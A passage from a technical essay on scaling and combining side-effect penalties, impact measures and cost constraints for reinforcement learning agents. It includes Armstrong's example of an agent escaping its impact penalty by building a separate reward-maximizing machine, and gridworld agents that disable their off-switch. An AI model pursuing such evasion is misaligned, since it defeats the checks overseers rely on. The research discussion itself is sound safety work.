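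If SCALE is the total attainable utility under the no-op, c still cancels but b does not. With γ = 0.996, adding 1 to every auxiliary reward adds 250 to every no-op value. An average no-op value of 200 would become 450, so all scaled penalties would shrink to 44% of their former size, and λ = 0.67 would have the same effect as λ = 0.30 did before. Adding the constant would therefore make the agent less cautious, even though it doesn't change which behavior is best for any auxiliary goal.

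The proof assumes that episodes never end. The term b/(1 − γ) is the value of an endless stream of payments, whereas a payment of 1 over 20 steps, the maximum length of an episode in the gridworlds, is worth only about 19. If an action ends the episode, the constant no longer drops out of the difference, and each version of SCALE behaves differently:

| Effect of adding 1 to every auxiliary reward | SCALE is a mild action's penalty | SCALE is the total under the no-op |
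|---|---|---|
| Scaled penalty of an ordinary action | unchanged | falls to 44% |
| Scaled penalty of ending the episode | more than doubles | stays at 1 |

The table assumes an average no-op value of 200 and episodes that never end unless the agent ends them. In both columns, ending the episode becomes 2.25 times as heavily penalized relative to an ordinary disruption. The constant therefore changes the trade-off between these two kinds of impact, and no choice of λ can undo that.

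The second statement concerns the primary reward. If the designer multiplies it by c, the designer must also multiply λ by c. If reaching the goal earned 100 points instead of 1, λ = 0.67 would leave the agent with 99.33 points for finishing, and the penalty would hardly matter. The agent would stop finishing at a threshold of λ = 100. SCALE removes the unit of the auxiliary rewards, but λ still depends on the unit of the primary reward.

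### One denominator for several goals

The first statement covers only a factor c that all auxiliary functions share. If the designer rescales one of them, its influence on the total changes. Suppose an agent has two auxiliary goals with no-op values of 10 and 1,000, and an action changes them by 5 and 50. The ratio of the sums, which is what Turner and colleagues use, is

(5 + 50) / (10 + 1,000) = 0.054

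The agent has lost half of what it could achieve on the first goal and only 5% on the second, but the score is close to 5%. A ratio of sums is an average of the goals' separate ratios, weighted by their no-op values, so the weights here are 1% and 99%. Multiplying the first auxiliary reward by 100 would raise its no-op value to 1,000, its change to 500, and the score to 0.275.

Turner's post *Attainable Utility Preservation* gives a different rule for several auxiliary goals, which is to scale each penalty separately and then average. The mean of the ratios is

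(5/10 + 50/1,000) / 2 = 0.275

This result stays the same when the designer rescales either goal. The two rules should give similar scores in the gridworlds, because Turner and colleagues drew all the auxiliary rewards from the same range, so the no-op values were similar in size. The difference would matter more in an application they suggest, where an agent first learns to handle vases, clean and make widgets, and then keeps the Q-values for those tasks as auxiliary goals, because a point for cleaning might not be comparable to a point for widgets.

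But a single goal can dominate the mean of ratios. If the agent could achieve only 0.01 points on some goal after the no-op, a change of 0.05 points would score 5. The mean also counts halving what the agent can achieve on one goal as equally bad as halving it on another, which is a judgment about the goals' importance even though it follows from a formula.

*Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) uses a separate denominator for each variable in a different kind of side-effect penalty. It trains agents to control chosen parts of their environment and penalizes changes in all other variables. A variable that ranges from 0 to k gets a weight of λ/k, so its part of the penalty lies between 0 and λ. This prevents variables with large ranges from dominating the penalty, but it doesn't account for their importance, and a small change in something fragile may matter more than a full-range change in something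 trivial.

### Doing without the denominator

Relative reachability lies between 0 and 1 by construction. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of a state as 1 if the agent is already there, and otherwise as the expected value of γ^N, where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get there by the best route. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states:

d = (1/|S|) Σ_x max( R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0 )

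Here s is the current state, s′ is the baseline state and |S| is the number of states. Each term is between 0 and 1, so the average is too. The average doesn't involve a reward function, so it has no arbitrary unit or constant to remove.

The score still depends on how the model divides the world into states, as disordering potential does. If a model has ten states and an action makes two of them unreachable, the penalty is 0.2 (ignoring discounting). If a modeler splits each of those two states into ten variants that the agent could choose between, the same action makes 20 of the 28 states unreachable, and the penalty is 0.71.

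Bounding the penalty also doesn't determine how much it should weigh against the task. Krakovna and colleagues multiplied the penalty by a coefficient β and tried eight values from 0.1 to 300, in worlds where the main reward was 50 points. They picked the best value separately for each penalty in each world, using a measure of performance that the agent couldn't observe. A designer who doesn't already know what safe behavior looks like couldn't tune β this way.

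They also tested attainable utility with a plain average in place of SCALE. With the stepwise baseline, this version did as well as relative reachability in all three worlds where they compared the two. This suggests that the denominator is unnecessary if the designer can tune the coefficient for each task.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, dropped SCALE as well:

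R_AUP(s,a) = R(s,a) − (λ/|𝓡|) Σ_i | Q_i(s,a) − Q_i(s,∅) |

Here |𝓡| is the number of auxiliary functions. They used SafeLife, a set of test worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. The agent earns rewards for building gray patterns or removing red ones, and should leave existing green patterns intact. A level can have billions of states, too many to assign each one a random reward. They instead trained a neural network to compress each observation into a single number, which they used as the only auxiliary reward.

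During training, they raised λ steadily from 0.001 to 0.1. They tuned this schedule on one task and used it on all four. They compared the method with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | higher | 28% as many |
| Build patterns, more green cells | lower | 63% as many |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% as many |
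| Remove red cells | about the same | about 75% as many |

An agent with a simpler penalty, which counted the cells that differed from their initial state, caused fewer side effects in two of the tasks. But when new cells appeared at random, this agent wandered and usually earned no reward.

In further tests on the first task, a final λ of 0.5 made the agent more conservative, and larger values made it stop moving. The gridworld agent also stopped finishing its task above a certain λ, but the designers could calculate that threshold in advance, whereas they had to find this agent's threshold by experiment.

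The plain average also makes λ depend on the network that produces the auxiliary reward. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli note that auxiliary rewards are not comparable across trials, so the same λ may have given the penalty a different weight relative to the task reward in each one. One schedule worked reasonably well everywhere, which suggests that the networks' outputs were similar in size. Reusing the old formula would not have been straightforward, because these outputs can be negative and the second version of SCALE requires positive rewards.

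If auxiliary rewards do lie between 0 and 1, the plain average has a fairly clear meaning. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli prove that if the agent can move between two states in at most k steps in either direction, attainable utility differs between them by at most (1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ). With their discount factor of 0.97, a change that takes one step to undo shifts attainable utility by at most 1 point, and one that takes ten steps shifts it by at most 8.8. The largest possible change is 33 points, and it would be 250 with the gridworlds' discount factor of 0.996. Making the agent more farsighted therefore also makes the penalty heavier, unless λ changes or a denominator compensates.

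The denominator reappears in Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which presents the gridworld method with SCALE intact.

### Powerful agents and the disadvantage of inaction

SCALE depends on the state, so the penalty for a given disruption changes with the state too. Suppose a designer uses the scaled penalty as one of the three criteria in the running example and gives it a weight of 10. The designer normalizes the other two criteria by 1 nat and 25 squared euros and gives each a weight of 1.

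| Attainable utility after the no-op | Sum for A | Sum for B | Sum for C | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 3.66 | 2.36 | 3.49 | B |
| 0.5 points | 8.16 | 5.36 | 4.24 | C |

The three actions cause the same changes in both rows. The agent switches from B to C only because it could achieve less by doing nothing.

Counting a loss as a share of what remains is defensible if the concern is damage to the agent's options. If the concern is that the agent might become too powerful, the penalty changes in the wrong direction, because an agent that doubles its attainable utility incurs a penalty of λ once, and afterward the penalty for the same disruption is half as large.

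In another proposal from 2020, Turner tried to fix this. He dropped the auxiliary functions and measured the agent's ability to pursue its own primary reward, since an agent gains power mainly to get more of that. He penalized only increases in this ability and divided them by the disadvantage of inaction:

λ · max( E[V(s_a)] − E[V(s_∅)], 0 ) / ( V(s) − Q(s,∅) )

V is the attainable utility of a state for the primary reward, s_a is the state after the action, and s_∅ is the state after the no-op. The denominator is how much worse it is to do nothing now than to act optimally. If the denominator is zero, the agent does nothing.

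This avoids the conflict in the Correction gridworld. The original agent without simulation disabled its off-switch at any λ up to 1, while the new version did so only at λ values up to 0.125. Finishing the level also no longer carried a penalty, so a designer could choose a λ that allowed both shutdown and useful work.

Dividing by the new denominator is close to range normalization over the available actions, with the no-op at one end and the best action at the other, so it exaggerates small differences. If the primary reward depends only on the state and the world is deterministic, the best action has a scaled penalty of 1/γ before multiplication by λ, whether it gains the agent a thousandth of a point or a thousand points.

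Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, derived this and concluded that the agent could never follow the optimal policy for the rest of time, because the penalties would add up to infinity. That conclusion seems too strong, since his sum discounts future rewards but not future penalties. If the penalties are discounted too, they add up to λ/(γ(1 − γ)), which is 168 points for λ = 0.67 and γ = 0.996. An agent that earned 1 point at every step would collect 250 discounted points, so it would still do better than one that earned nothing. But the penalty is still a fixed amount for acting optimally and doesn't measure how much power the agent gains.

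Shah then asked what would happen with a constant denominator. He assumed that the world is deterministic, that rewards depend only on the state, and that the no-op leaves everything as it is. He also considered only actions that leave the agent at least as well placed as waiting would. The penalty for moving from state s_i to state s_{i+1} is then

λ ( V(s_{i+1}) − V(s_i) )

Adding up these penalties over the episode, with a discount of γ^i at step i, makes most of them cancel. Each state's value V(s_i) appears once with a factor of λγ^{i−1}, when the agent enters the state, and once with a factor of −λγ^i, when it leaves. The remainder is λγ^{i−1}(1 − γ)V(s_i). Apart from a constant that depends on the starting state, the agent behaves as if its reward in each state were

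R(s) − k·V(s), with k = λ(1 − γ)/γ

The agent thus loses points for being in good states, in proportion to how good they are for its goal. With λ = 0.67 and γ = 0.996, the agent loses 0.67 points per step in a state from which it could collect 250 points, even if it reached that state without disrupting anything. Shah compared this to satisficing (settling for a good enough result) and to quantilization (the random choice among good actions described in the first section).

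That might be acceptable to a designer who wants a non-maximizing agent, but the score would be a poor criterion for disruption. The argument does not apply to the original penalty, because absolute changes don't cancel. An agent that gains 10 points of attainable utility and then loses them is penalized for both changes.

### Agents that restrict their own future actions

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, raised an objection that affects every version of the penalty. Attainable utility is the most that the agent itself could achieve, so the agent can keep its attainable utility low by limiting what it can do later. For example, it could build a second machine that pursues the primary reward with great power and also restrains the agent. That machine could transform the world while the agent's attainable utility stayed close to its no-op value.

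The agent must also avoid a penalty while building the machine. In Armstrong's example, construction takes N steps. If the agent finishes on time, the machine restrains it for one step and then starts maximizing the reward. If the agent pauses for a step, the machine starts running one step later but skips the restraint. The maximizing begins at the same time in both cases, so building and doing nothing have the same value at each step, and the measured change is zero. Once the machine exists, the agent can do nothing forever without a penalty.

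Scaling cannot help here, because zero stays zero whatever the denominator or λ. Turner largely agreed with the objection. He had hoped that measuring the agent's ability to pursue its own goal would remove the incentive to build such a machine, but Armstrong's example works against that version too.

The underlying difficulty is that the penalty concerns the agent's own options. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) contrasts attainable utility preservation on this point with its own method, which puts a limit on harm to the recipient of care ahead of the agent's goal. In a note added to his post in 2021, Turner also acknowledged that a robot's attainable utilities reflect its effects on nearby objects but may not reflect its effects on the other side of the world.

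### Uses in 2025

Two papers from 2025 build on the penalty, and neither keeps SCALE. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu et al., 2025) trains an agent in a gridworld where large water vats, some with a person trapped inside, stand between it and its goal. The agent can smash the vats. It has random auxiliary rewards between 0 and 1 and is penalized for the average decrease in attainable utility compared with the no-op. A second term rewards it for increasing the trapped person's attainable utility, which it estimates with the same Q-values.

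In the simplest world without a trapped person, 99.5% of vats survived with the penalty and 3.8% without it. When somebody was trapped, the penalty alone prevented almost every rescue, and adding the second term raised the rescue rate to 99.8%. Both terms use the same Q-values, so equal weights at least compare quantities in the same unit, but the primary reward still has its own unit. Tong and colleagues found similar behavior for most weights from 1 to 20, but at 1 the penalty was too weak to stop the agent from smashing vats to take a shortcut. They count only decreases, an approach that failed the Correction test in the earlier experiments, and their gridworld has no off-switch that would reveal the problem.

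*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) adapts the penalty to agents that are uncertain about the state of the world. Each auxiliary utility assigns a state a number between 0 and 1, for example 1 if the off-switch works and 0 if it doesn't. The penalty is the average absolute difference between the expected utilities before and after an action. It lies between 0 and 1 without a denominator because it uses the utility of a state rather than a sum of rewards over many future steps. The no-op in this model leaves the world as it is, so the baseline is the present state. Changes that would have happened anyway could therefore count against the agent.

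Low impact is the fourth of five terms in the agent's objective, after deference to people, access to the off-switch and truthfulness, and ahead of the task. For low impact to take priority over the task, its weight must exceed the task's weight by a factor proportional to B, the largest absolute value the task's utility can take. Multiplying the task's utility by 100 would multiply both B and the required factor by 100. λ requires the same adjustment when the primary reward changes scale.

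## Stating limits in each criterion's own unit

A designer may well know that a standard deviation of 5 euros is tolerable and one of 50 euros is not, without knowing how many squared euros of variance one nat is worth. Several methods only require the designer to set a target, a tolerance or a limit for each criterion, in that criterion's own unit. Most of these methods still trade the criteria off at some rate, which follows from the chosen levels or from whichever actions are available.

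### Deviations from targets

Goal programming grew out of a 1955 paper by Charnes, Cooper and Ferguson on executive pay at General Electric. The user sets a target for each quantity, and the method minimizes the unwanted deviations from the targets. González-Pachón and Romero (2010), in *Goal Programming*, base it on satisficing, which they see as the way people decide in complex organizations. For a safety criterion with target t_j, only an excess is unwanted:

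p_j(a) = max(g_j(a) − t_j, 0)

The excesses have different units, so the method divides each one by a normalizer before adding them. González-Pachón and Romero suggest dividing by the target, which turns each excess into a percentage of its target. Zero-to-one scaling, another common choice, divides by the range, as range normalization does. Suppose the designer in the running example sets targets of 1 nat, 4 squared euros and 0.20 points, and takes the ranges from the three available actions.

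| Action | Excess (nats) | Excess (squared euros) | Excess (points) | Sum, percentage scaling | Sum, zero-to-one scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 150% | 0.90 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 0 | 125% | 1.00 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0 | 250% | 1.40 |

B wins with percentages, but A wins with zero-to-one scaling. With percentages, 4 squared euros count as much as one nat because those are the two targets. With zero-to-one scaling, the ranges make 2.5 squared euros count as much as one nat. Zero-to-one scaling also has the weakness of range normalization, since a new action can change the ranges.

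Percentages have a different problem, because the target sets both the desired level and how much each point of excess counts. If the designer lowers the third target from 0.20 to 0.01 points, each point of excess counts 20 times as much. The sums become 3,000% for A, 2,025% for B and 650% for C, so C wins, almost entirely because of the third criterion. The designer wanted less disruption, but may not have wanted to make entropy and variance nearly irrelevant. With a target of zero, the formula divides by zero, as González-Pachón and Romero point out. Zero is the ideal score for most safety criteria and therefore an obvious target.

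Incommensurability is an old difficulty in the field. Tamiz and Jones (1997) discuss ways to overcome it in *An Example of Good Modelling Practice in Goal Programming*.

### A desired level and a limit

Andrzej Wierzbicki, who worked at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, developed a related approach called the reference point method. In *The Use of Reference Objectives in Multiobjective Optimization* (1979), he concluded that any point in the space of objectives, attainable or not, can take the place of weights. The later version in Wierzbicki's *Reference Point Methods in Vector Optimization and Decision Support* (1998) asks for two levels on each objective, one that would be good to reach and one that the result should reach if at all possible. Wierzbicki calls them the aspiration level and the reservation level. For a safety criterion, they are a desired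 level b_j and a higher limit l_j. Between them, the score is

h_j(a) = (g_j(a) − b_j) / (l_j − b_j)

This score is 0 at the desired level and 1 at the limit (Wierzbicki's own scores run in the opposite direction). Suppose the designer wants 0.5 nats, 1 squared euro and no change in attainable utility, and sets the limits at 2.5 nats, 25 squared euros and 0.25 points. If the formula also applies beyond the limits, the scores are as follows.

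| Action | Disordering potential | Variance | Change in attainable utility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.13 | 1.20 | 2.08 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 1.38 |
| C | 1.25 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 1.66 |

B has the lowest sum and is the only action within all three limits. The gaps between the levels are 2 nats and 24 squared euros, so in the sum, 12 squared euros count as much as one nat. Ogryczak (2001), in *On goal programming formulations of the reference point method*, states that the two levels implicitly define a weight equal to one divided by the gap between them.

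The scores are therefore on a common scale again, and its unit is the gap between desirable and barely acceptable. Adding them assumes that crossing this gap is equally bad on every criterion. A designer can examine that assumption more easily than a weight per squared euro, and a new action does not change it. But moving a limit changes the trade-off even for actions well within it. If the designer raises the limit on variance to 100 squared euros, the agent will accept 49.5 squared euros of variance to avoid one nat.

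Wierzbicki combines the scores by taking the worst one and adding a small multiple ε of their sum. This guarantees that no exchange still available after the method has chosen would gain more than 1 + 1/ε units on one score for each unit lost on another. With ε = 0.1, the bound is 11. He notes that it holds only between the rescaled scores. With the gaps above, it corresponds to 132 squared euros per nat.

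His method also needs estimates of each objective's range, because outside the two levels he scales the scores by the distance to the best or worst value. The best value comes from optimizing the objective alone. The worst value is the worst among results where no objective can be improved without making another worse. This value is hard to compute and can change when the designer adds an objective. Ogryczak describes a version without ranges, in which improvements beyond the desired level count only a small fraction as much as improvements before it.

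Stating two levels per criterion should suit an aspiration-based agent, whose user already states an acceptable range for the Total. But the reference point method keeps improving results that have passed the desired level, while an agent designed to avoid optimization could give all such results a score of zero. The method also assumes that someone reviews its proposals. *A Mathematical Basis for Satisficing Decision Making* (Wierzbicki, 1980) models the user as a boss who sets levels and a program as the staff who draw up plans. A boss who dislikes a plan changes the levels, and the staff try again. An agent that acts hundreds of times without supervision gets no such corrections, so its levels have to be right from the start.

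### Filters and strict orders

Heitzig's SatisfIA project proposes filters as a way to prevent unwanted trade-offs. The agent keeps only the actions whose score on the first criterion lies within a tenth of the range above the minimum:

g_1(a) ≤ min g_1 + 0.1 · (max g_1 − min g_1)

It then filters the remaining actions by the second criterion, and so on, and uses the softmin rule on the last one.

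Suppose the first criterion in the running example is the change in attainable utility. A, B and C score 0.30, 0.20 and 0.05 points, so the cutoff is 0.05 + 0.1 · 0.25 = 0.075 and only C passes. Adding an action E with a score of 2.55 raises the cutoff to 0.05 + 0.1 · 2.50 = 0.30, so A, B and C all pass. If disordering potential is the second criterion, the next cutoff is 1.2 nats and the agent chooses B. Adding E therefore changes the choice from C to B, even though E fails the first filter.

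The filter tolerates more damage from the other options when the worst option is worse, which is an awkward property for a safety rule. When only two actions are available, the filter is too strict instead. The cutoff lies a tenth of the way from the better score to the worse one, so the worse action always fails, even if the difference is trivial.

A cutoff in absolute units avoids both problems. The agent could keep every action that scores within 0.16 points of the best. B and C would then pass and A would not, with or without E. But someone has to justify the 0.16 points, and rescale them by the same factor if the auxiliary reward function is ever rescaled. Tolerances can also add up, so an agent that loses 0.16 points in each of 100 decisions may lose 16 points in total. A fixed ceiling, such as 0.25 points whatever the best action scores, does not loosen when all the options are bad,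 but it may rule out every action.

A strict order sets the tolerance to zero. The agent minimizes the first criterion and uses the second only to break ties. Because the agent uses only the order of the scores, changing a criterion's unit has no effect, and neither does counting entropy in equally likely outcomes instead of nats. However, a strict order makes the exchange rate between criteria infinite. If attainable utility comes first, the agent would choose C over an action that changes attainable utility by 0.0501 points instead of 0.05, even if that other action had no variance and no disordering potential. Scores that the agent estimates from data almost never tie exactly, so estimation errors in the first criterion would usually determine the choice, and the remaining criteria would have no effect.

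Experience with goal programming suggests that designers overlook this. Many goal programming models rank goals in strict priority levels. González-Pachón and Romero report that Amador and Romero checked more than twenty published applications for redundant goals, meaning goals that could not affect the result. All but one application had at least one redundant priority level, about half had two or more, and over a quarter of all the goals were redundant. Redundancy was common even though these models had targets, which create ties because every solution that meets a target is equally good. González-Pachón and Romero warn that very ambitious targets make redundancy more likely.

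In reinforcement learning, Abdolmaleki and colleagues mention similar methods that optimize one objective while keeping the others at specified thresholds, sometimes with slack. Thresholds let later criteria affect the choice, but each threshold must again be stated in its criterion's own unit.

### Limits on expected cost

In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent receives costs as well as rewards. It looks for the policy with the highest expected reward J among those whose expected cost J_C is at most d. The usual method adds a Lagrange multiplier λ, which cannot be negative:

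L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

As the agent improves its policy for the current multiplier λ, λ rises when the cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. The multiplier is an exchange rate, in points of reward per unit of cost. The designer chooses the limit, and these updates determine λ.

In the running example, suppose the agent may choose at random among A, B and C, and should minimize its average variance score while keeping its average disordering potential at or below 1.5 nats. The best policy chooses A and B half the time each, and its average variance score is 6.5 squared euros. Relaxing the limit by 0.1 nats would let the agent choose A 10 percentage points more often and lower the average by 0.5 squared euros, so the multiplier is 5 squared euros per nat. If the money is measured in cents, the multiplier becomes 50,000 squared cents per nat and the policy stays the same.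 Adding the inferior action D from earlier changes nothing either, because the best policy never uses it. Both are clear advantages over range normalization.

But if the limit is 2.5 nats, the agent always chooses A and the multiplier is zero. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) states the general rule that, where the method settles, the multiplier is positive only if the cost is exactly at the limit. Below the limit, the agent gives up nothing to reduce the cost further. This suits a budget better than a hazard that gets worse with every unit.

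*Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the method to a limit on average power, which engineers already budget for. The multiplier adjusts to the value needed for each vehicle and task. However, its fixed minimum and maximum depend on the unit of reward, as a minimum temperature in soft actor-critic does. If rewards were much larger, the maximum could be too low to keep the vehicle within its budget.

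A multiplier can also grow without lowering the cost. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* describes a one-step problem in which the agent's cost predictor does not recognize an unsafe action. The measured cost stays above the limit, so the multiplier rises forever, but the agent cannot tell which change would lower the cost. Even when the predictions are good, the guarantee applies to the long-run average and does not bound the number of episodes that exceed the limit.

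### Reward scale and the speed of the multiplier

Stating a limit in the cost's own unit makes the ideal policy independent of the size of the rewards, but learning still depends on it. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, consider two tasks that are identical except that one has rewards ρ times as large. The best policy is the same, while the right multiplier is ρ times as large. The standard update is

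λ ← max(0, λ + K (J_C − d))

Suppose K is 0.001 and the agent exceeds the limit by 10 units. Each update then adds 0.01 to λ, so λ needs 100 updates to reach 1. If the rewards are ten times as large, λ has to reach 10, which takes 1,000 updates at the same excess. The agent breaks the limit for much longer, and with a physical robot those violations would happen in the real world.

Changing the unit of cost has an even stronger effect. If the designer multiplies the costs and the limit by 10, the required multiplier λ falls to a tenth while each update becomes ten times as large, so λ moves 100 times as fast relative to the value it must reach.

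Stooke and colleagues' main contribution is a multiplier that also responds to the present excess and to how fast the cost is rising, which reduces overshooting. To deal with scale, they add a factor to the cost's part of the policy update:

β = ‖∇J‖ / ‖∇J_C‖

The two gradients are the directions in which a change to the policy would increase the reward and the cost fastest, and the bars stand for their lengths. With this factor, reward and cost influence the policy equally at λ = 1. Stooke and colleagues tested it in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards, after multiplying the rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10. Learning differed dramatically among the three versions without the factor, but the costs, rewards and multipliers followed nearly identical paths once it was added. The factor is a moving normalizer, like those that use running statistics, but it does less harm here because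 the multiplier keeps adjusting until the agent meets the limit. A change in the factor therefore affects how quickly the agent gets there more than where it ends up.

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) reports that multiplier methods are sensitive to the learning rate because expected costs vary so much in size between environments. Its remedy is to replace the cost term with a safety term that always lies between −1 and 0. A bounded term is easier to control, but the designer again has to choose its weight relative to the reward.

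*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) adds limits to GRPO, the method that compares a group of attempts at the same task. For each rule, it records 1 if an attempt breaks the rule and 0 if it doesn't, so every limit is a rate. In the paper's simplest test, an agent crossing a grid should step on lava in at most 1% of cases and run low on battery in at most 1%. A designer can state and compare such limits without knowing the size of the reward.

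Normalization made the criteria's units matter again. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which depends on the multipliers if the program combines reward and costs first. Suppose the rewards in a group of eight attempts have a standard deviation of 1, and one attempt hits lava, giving a lava cost that is uncorrelated with the reward and has a standard deviation of 0.33. Raising the lava multiplier from 1 to 10 raises the standard deviation of the sum from 1.05 to 3.46, which cuts the reward's influence from 0.95 to 0.29. The influence of every other constraint falls by the same proportion in that group, but groups where no attempt hits lava are unaffected. The overall balance among the reward and the other constraints can therefore change even though their multipliers have not.

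Girgis and colleagues standardize the reward and each cost separately, then apply the multipliers. This made learning more stable on the grid. It also kept the agents closer to their limits on the grid, a driving benchmark and a mathematics task, with task performance as good or better. They acknowledge that the agent no longer optimizes exactly the original objective. For example, if one of eight attempts is a violation, it ends up 3.0 units from the others, but if four are violations, the gap is only 2.0 units. This would be a distortion with fixed weights, but the multiplier can compensate because it rises as long as violations are too frequent.

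*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removes the multiplier's learning rate. For a fixed policy with cost c and limit d, the multiplier λ is chosen to minimize λ(d − c). This expression is linear in λ, so the exact solution jumps between zero and the highest permitted value. Adding a quadratic term and a term based on the variance of the cost makes the solution unique and continuous, and a simple search finds it. On the HASARD benchmark, the method earned a higher mean reward than the human baseline in 6 of 18 combinations of task and difficulty.

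The quadratic term has a unit of its own. If it is κλ²/2 and there is no other addition, the answer is

λ = (c − d) / κ

for costs above the limit. When all rewards become ten times as large, the required λ does too, so κ has to shrink to a tenth to leave the behavior unchanged. In this simplified version, λ is positive only while the cost exceeds the limit, so the agent settles slightly above it. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* proves bounds on how far its own method can miss the limit.

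### Budgets of influence

Abdolmaleki and colleagues object that limits on outcomes are often hard to state. Nobody knows in advance, for instance, how much effort a robot's motors will need for a task. Their method, which limits how far each objective may move the policy, avoids this. For objective k with a budget of ε_k nats, it multiplies the probability of each action by a factor proportional to exp(Q_k(s,a)/η_k). The temperature η_k is the value of η that minimizes

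η ε_k + η E_s log E_a exp(Q_k(s,a)/η)

where the averages run over states and over the present policy's actions. If Q_k and η both become 20 times as large, so does the whole expression, which is why the temperature grows in step with the rewards and cancels their unit.

The budgets do imply exchange rates, however. For a small budget, the divergence is about σ_k²/(2η_k²), where σ_k is the typical standard deviation of Q_k among the actions in a state. Setting this equal to ε_k gives η_k ≈ σ_k/√(2ε_k), so

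Q_k/η_k ≈ √(2ε_k) · Q_k/σ_k

The method thus divides each objective by its standard deviation and multiplies it by a weight of √(2ε_k), so a budget four times as large doubles the weight. In the running example, if the agent starts by choosing A, B and C equally often, the standard deviations are 0.82 nats, 2.05 squared euros and 0.10 points. The first update then favors C if the budgets are equal, but B if the budget for disordering potential is four times as large. The rates drift as the policy changes, like other statistics gathered during training. Each temperature covers many states, though, so the method does not magnify trivial differences in a single state.

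Abdolmaleki and colleagues found that the result depends on the ratio of the budgets and hardly at all on their overall size. They tested this on a standard problem in which a submarine can collect one of ten treasures, with the more valuable ones farther away. Using 303 budget settings, they found all ten of the best compromises between value and time. Weighted sums produced eight from 101 settings, and the researchers expected that better-chosen weights would produce the other two.

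The humanoid running task shows how much a change of scale harms weighted sums. With the original energy penalty, the hypervolume was 5.0 million for weighted sums and 5.9 million for budgets. With a penalty ten times as large, it was 26 million and 69 million, but the reference point was also ten times as low, so these figures have to be divided by ten for comparison. On that basis, weighted sums fell from 5.0 to 2.6 million, while budgets stayed at roughly the same level, with 6.9 million. Weighted sums did better than budgets when a simulated humanoid had to imitate recorded human movements, a task whose objectives mostly agree. Their hypervolume there was 13% higher.

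Giving a safety criterion a budget of influence does not determine how much disruption or disorder the final policy causes. A limit on the outcome is more useful when the designer can name a tolerable level.

### Moving a criterion into the aspiration set

An aspiration-based agent already obeys limits on its evaluation metrics, so a designer could add a safety criterion as another metric. For example, the aspiration could require an expected Total of 14 apples and an expected energy use of at most 2 kilowatt-hours. As long as it met the energy limit, the agent would not trade energy against the other criteria. If the designer wants a trade-off, the aspiration set can include one. In Dima and colleagues' example, a user who asks for fruit at no more than one euro apiece has stated an exchange rate between money and fruit.

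A designer can state a limit in a criterion's own unit only if the criterion is an expected total, where each transition adds an amount that depends on the state, the action and the next state. Energy use qualifies, and so does the change in attainable utility, since the agent can compute each action's score in advance and add up the scores over the episode. Divergence from a default policy does not qualify, because its formula includes the probability that the agent takes an action, which depends on the agent's policy. Disordering potential describes what the agent could do from a state. The designer could limit the expected sum of the potentials of the states the agent visits, but that sum also grows with the number of steps.

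Variance is not an expected total, but the expected square of the Total can be one if the state records the Total so far. If that running Total is x and the next Delta is f, the square grows by 2xf + f². In the shopping problem with an aspiration of exactly 2.5 apples, limiting the variance to 2 squared apples means limiting the expected square to 2 + 2.5² = 8.25. The plan of walking with probability 5/6 meets this limit with an expected square of 7.5, but the plan of taking public transport exceeds it with 10.5.

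But suppose the aspiration is any expected Total from 2 to 3 apples, with a variance of at most 1. Two policies with expected Totals of 2 and 3 may each have a variance of 1. If the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between them, the expected Total is 2.5 and the variance is 1.25, which is too high. Dima and colleagues' method can't use this set of acceptable results because it requires a convex set, in which every mixture of acceptable results is also acceptable. The designer could replace it with a slightly stricter convex set by requiring the expected square of the Total to be at most 7.25 + 5(e − 2.5), where e is the expected Total. This limit matches the original at 2.5 apples and is stricter by 0.25 squared apples at 2 and 3.

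Any limit on an expectation allows rare disasters. An expected disruption of 0.5 points can mean 0.5 points every time, or 50 points in one episode out of a hundred. Dima and colleagues describe a helpful kind of metric, which is 1 if an episode ends in a certain kind of state and 0 otherwise, so its expected Total is the probability of ending in such a state. The user can then set a minimum probability for a desirable event and a maximum for an undesirable one, such as 0.1% for ending the day with a broken vase. The designer still has to decide which states count as disasters and how much risk is acceptable, but probabilities have no arbitrary unit.

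Each added metric requires more computation, since the agent needs another reference policy and has to solve larger problems at every step. It also leaves the agent fewer policies to choose from when it applies the remaining criteria, and if the combined limits are too strict, there may be none. Units still have a minor influence on the search for reference policies, so measuring energy in joules instead of kilowatt-hours can change the agent's behavior within the limits.

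## What each combining rule requires of the scales

Limits and filters rule out some actions, but several usually remain, and the agent has to combine each action's scores to choose among them. It could add the scores, use only the worst, multiply them or compare ranks. These rules need different information about the scales, so a designer who can't say how many squared euros are as bad as one nat may still be able to use some of them.

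We can find out what a rule requires of the scales by changing something arbitrary about them, such as the unit of money, and checking whether this can change which action the rule selects. In *Meaningful environmental indices*, the economists Ebert and Welsch (2004) use this test for indices that combine several kinds of pollution. They call an index meaningful if no permissible change of scale can alter how it ranks two situations.

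| Rule | Changes of scale that never alter the choice | What the designer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | the same factor for all criteria, and a separate constant for each | how much of one criterion is as bad as a given amount of another |
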